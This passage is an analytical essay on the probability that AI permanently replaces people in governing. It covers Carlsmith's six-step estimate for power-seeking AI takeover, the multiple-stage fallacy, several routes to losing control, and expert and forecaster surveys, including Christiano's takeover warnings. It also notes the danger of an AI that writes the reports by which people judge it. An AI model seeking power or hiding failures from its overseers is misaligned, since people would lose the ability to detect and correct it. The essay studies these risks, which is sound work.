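Lost skill is only one thing that could make delegation to AI permanent. To take back control, people also need to find out that something has gone wrong, which is difficult if the AI they are judging writes all the reports. They then need someone to remove the AI. Human soldiers and officials can change sides when a ruler loses an election, but automated ones may go on obeying whoever controls them. Enough people also have to want the change, and a population that depended on one AI system for its income, medicine and transport might put up with a great deal before it risked losing them.

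These requirements for reversing a delegation can fail at different times, so there may be no single moment when it becomes irreversible. A country could lose the skill in 2035, the independent information in 2038 and the loyal soldiers in 2041, and keep the legal right for ever. Whether it appeared to have handed over power would depend on which of these someone checked, and checking the legal right would be easiest but would reveal the least.

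Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, wants AI companies to tell the government how much of their own development work they have automated. A government could also track how many of its own functions it has automated. Every few years, it could run its tax office or one of its ministries without AI for a month, much as hospitals test their emergency generators. The exercise would be expensive, and the service would probably be worse while it lasted. But if a ministry could not get through the month, the government would find out before the ministry's former officials were too old to return and train others.

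## How much certainty reaches the conclusion

Someone who is 99 per cent sure that AI will keep improving still has several steps to go before reaching replacement. For AI to replace people permanently in governing society, for example, at least five things have to be true:

1. AI keeps improving.
2. It surpasses people at the work that governing depends on.
3. People build and use such systems instead of holding them back.
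4. These systems come to make most of society's important decisions.
5. People cannot take those decisions back.

To find the chance that all five are true, a forecaster estimates the probability of each one, assuming that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the results. With 99 per cent for the first claim and 80 per cent for each of the others, this gives

0.99 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

or 41 per cent. With 95 per cent for each of the other four, it gives 0.99 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. A forecaster can therefore think every step likely and still think the conclusion less likely than not. Greater certainty about progress hardly helps. If the first claim were 100 per cent certain, the 41 per cent would rise by less than half a percentage point. To be 95 per cent sure of the conclusion, the forecaster would have to be about 99 per cent sure of each of the other four steps.

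The probabilities have to be conditional because otherwise the forecaster counts the same doubt twice. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that people build and use these systems. If they do, there is an 80 per cent chance that the systems come to make most of the important decisions, and if they don't, there is no chance. The overall chance that AI comes to make most of those decisions is then 40 per cent. Multiplying that by 50 per cent again would give 20 per cent, which is too low because the 40 per cent already allows for the possibility that people don't build and use the systems.

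### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns systems that can make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best people at something that brings great power, such as science or military strategy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 such systems would cause an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth.

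| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Chance of every step so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
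| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. The lowest and highest figures he found plausible for the steps gave results of about 1 and 40 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

His total is an estimate for takeover. It leaves out a deliberate handover, which he thinks might even be right if people chose it with full knowledge. His last step is a judgement about value, so his estimate for whether people lose power is the figure before that step, 5.4 per cent.

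The rapid progress since 2021 mostly affects the first two steps. If both were certain, Carlsmith's other figures would give

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

or about 10 per cent. Complete certainty that people can build powerful AI and have strong reasons to would therefore only double his original estimate. The rest depends on how hard it is to make such systems safe, whether people use unsafe ones, and whether they can contain the damage.

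There is a new kind of evidence about the fourth step. Carlsmith expected a good number of "warning shots", meaning smaller failures that would prompt recalls, new laws or international agreements before anything worse happened. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him as saying that the previous three to six months had brought roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something really bad. If he is right, the warning shots have begun, and this step now depends on how well people respond to them.

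*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes a similar argument but adds a separate step, the claim that some AI systems will know they are AI and whether they are still in training. The number of steps is partly the writer's choice, which is awkward if adding steps tends to lower the overall probability.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky argues that forecasters tend to underestimate a claim's probability when they split it into many stages, give each a modest probability, and multiply them together. He calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example comes from the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50 per cent chance, which put Trump's overall chance at 0.5⁶, or less than 2 per cent.

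Trump's victory alone doesn't show that the method was wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Better evidence is that after he had passed four stages, the method implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him about 75 per cent. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that Silver had probably imagined the later stages without updating his beliefs about a candidate who had already survived the earlier ones.

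Forecasters also hesitate to give high probabilities. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, points out that the markets' 75 per cent required something like 80 per cent for one remaining stage and 90 per cent for the other, which would have sounded overconfident. The error grows with the number of stages. Suppose a claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and a forecaster splits it into four equally likely stages. Each stage should get about 95 per cent. If the forecaster never goes above 90 per cent, the total is at most 66 per cent with four stages and 35 per cent with ten.

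This is a serious objection to the 41 per cent in the first example, because someone who chose 80 per cent for each step just to sound moderate has no good reason to believe the result. Multiplying is still correct if the probabilities are. One remedy is to look at the opposite conclusion. Giving 80 per cent to each of the four later steps implies a 59 per cent chance that AI never permanently takes over government. A forecaster who finds that much too high should raise some of the probabilities. Carlsmith tried something similar by restating his argument with fewer premises and in a positive form, though he doubted that this removed much bias.

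He also warns that using very few premises can hide how many things have to happen. Public arguments about AI commonly leave premises unstated. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and the reasoning behind them from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. In 76 per cent of cases, the argument relied on at least one premise the speaker never stated. Speakers left out about a third of their causal claims, but less than a tenth of their claims about current facts. The models had to infer the missing premises, so these figures depend partly on how the models interpreted the interviews. But the pattern fits the three-line argument for replacement, which includes the claim that AI is improving but leaves out how improvement leads to power.

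### Several routes to the same end

A chain can also give too low a total because the conclusion may be true even if one of the steps is false. People could lose control of government through a takeover, a gradual loss or a deliberate handover. If each has a 30 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

or 66 per cent. Every route is unlikely, yet the outcome is likely. If people block one route completely, the chance is still 51 per cent.

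Carlsmith accepts the point for his own estimate. He called his 5 per cent a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't fit his premises. An estimate for replacement in general could need a much larger correction, because his six steps describe only takeover.

But the 66 per cent depends on the routes being independent, and they probably are not. All three become much more likely if people build superintelligence. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that people build it, that each route then has a 60 per cent chance independently of the others, and that none can happen without it. Each route still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one happening falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or about 47 per cent. The table compares this case with some others.

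| How the three routes are related | Chance of at least one | Chance after blocking one route |
|---|---|---|
| No two can both happen | 90% | 60% |
| Independent | 66% | 51% |
| All need superintelligence | 47% | 42% |
| All happen or none do | 30% | 30% |

Where the routes share a cause, acting on that cause can do more than blocking one route. In the third row, halving the chance of superintelligence would cut the total from 47 to 23 per cent, while ruling out takeover would cut it only to 42. Ruling out takeover might achieve even less if people then trusted AI more. If the chance of a handover, given superintelligence, rose from 60 to 80 per cent, the total would fall only to 46.

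Adding up routes carelessly can make an estimate much too high, just as adding stages can make it much too low. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. If they tended to occur together, it could be as low as 10 per cent. The experts' answers about single risks don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

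There can be several routes to safety too. In the interviews that Koçak and colleagues studied, Yann LeCun gave three parallel reasons for thinking that catastrophic risks are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used a single long chain of reasoning to argue that nobody can control superintelligence forever.

### What forecasters say

Forecasters give very different probabilities, partly because they are answering different questions. The largest survey of AI researchers is still the one AI Impacts ran in October 2023. It received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). AI Impacts asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human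 species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

That question doesn't give a date, and it combines extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't show how likely the researchers thought either one was. The answers also depended on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about the same outcome when caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for the first question, even though loss of control is only one way the outcome could happen.

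The survey's forecasts of automation varied even more. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50 per cent chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, so most of that 69-year gap must come from how the questions were asked.

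More recent surveys ask about narrower events. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people within a five-year period. The median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10 per cent if it progresses fast enough to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The second estimate comes close to testing whether replacement follows from progress, because it assumes the progress, and the median expert still thought a catastrophe unlikely. But such a catastrophe differs from replacement, because AI could take over government without killing a tenth of humanity, and the survivors of a disaster that killed that many could still be in charge.

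In another of the institute's surveys, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. The survey defined AGI as AI that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as they do. This is a forecast of ability, and even if it came true, an employer might well keep a person who was slightly worse than the AI but cost a fifth as much.

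Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened his first lecture by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano defined takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and people can no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but treated that as a separate question.

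In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover within a year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1, and said it would be significantly higher if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports a three-year figure of nearly 50 per cent if the companies fail to take proactive steps. That estimate is conditional, and Christiano thinks the companies should act. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying of their work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now".

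His warnings can easily be made to sound more certain than they were. He told the Toronto audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for roughly a quarter of deaths, so an AI accident could be the most likely cause with a probability of only 30 per cent. The subtitle of Wells' article attributes a stronger claim to him, that AI "will probably kill most of us".

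Ege Erdil, a Mechanize founder who is now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is mainly forecasting capability and automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would improve itself explosively within three years on a roughly fixed supply of chips. He helped write the essay that calls full automation inevitable, but his median date for it was 2040, meaning he thinks it is as likely to come after that year as before.

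Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of such an explosion above 50 per cent. When Patel introduced him as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him with a conditional forecast of takeover, saying that people would probably lose control to misaligned AI unless the companies slowed down substantially.

Estimates also vary widely depending on who answers and in what format. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger discussed it at length. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. At a Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median answer to a version of the AI Impacts question was between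 40 and 60 per cent, but they had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in 2023 about human extinction by 2100, the median was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, but about 750,000 times lower when they answered as "1 in X".

Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The models' answers varied far less than those of the surveyed researchers. They are not independent support for the figure, because the models were trained on human writing that includes the published surveys.

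A good record of forecasting AI progress is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting replacement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group whose median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of the forecasters also gave more than a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction from AI that could outdo people at every task. Their accuracy is a reason to take their next forecast of test scores seriously, but their forecasts about extinction cannot yet be checked.

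### Acting on a risk short of certainty

A risk can justify strong action without being close to certain. Scher and colleagues support their proposed halt to superintelligence by citing Yoshua Bengio's 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent. Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might be enough to justify such action, without relying on the interests of people born thousands of years from now.

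American government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. Suppose the risk that AI kills everyone is 5 per cent, and a safety measure would cut it to 4 per cent. In a country of 340 million people, that prevents 3.4 million deaths on average. At $10 million each, the measure is worth $34 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Agencies chose that value for small risks such as road accidents, and a country could not pay so much. But even a hundredth of the sum, $340 billion, would pay for a lot of safety research and inspection.

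The exact probability matters more for expensive measures. At the sceptics' 0.12 per cent, cutting the risk by a fifth would be worth about $800 billion by the same method. That could justify better security at AI companies, but perhaps not a long halt to a technology that might add trillions to the economy and cure diseases. At the concerned group's 20 per cent, the same cut would be worth $136 trillion, and a halt looks much easier to defend. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than those two groups do, and they agreed that the world needs a serious plan whichever of them is right.

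This calculation applies to extinction. Erdil's date for full automation and the experts' 80 per cent for AGI don't belong in it, because people might live well after either. The measure's value also depends on how far it lowers the risk. Halving a 10 per cent risk prevents a great many deaths on average, but a measure against something truly inevitable prevents none.
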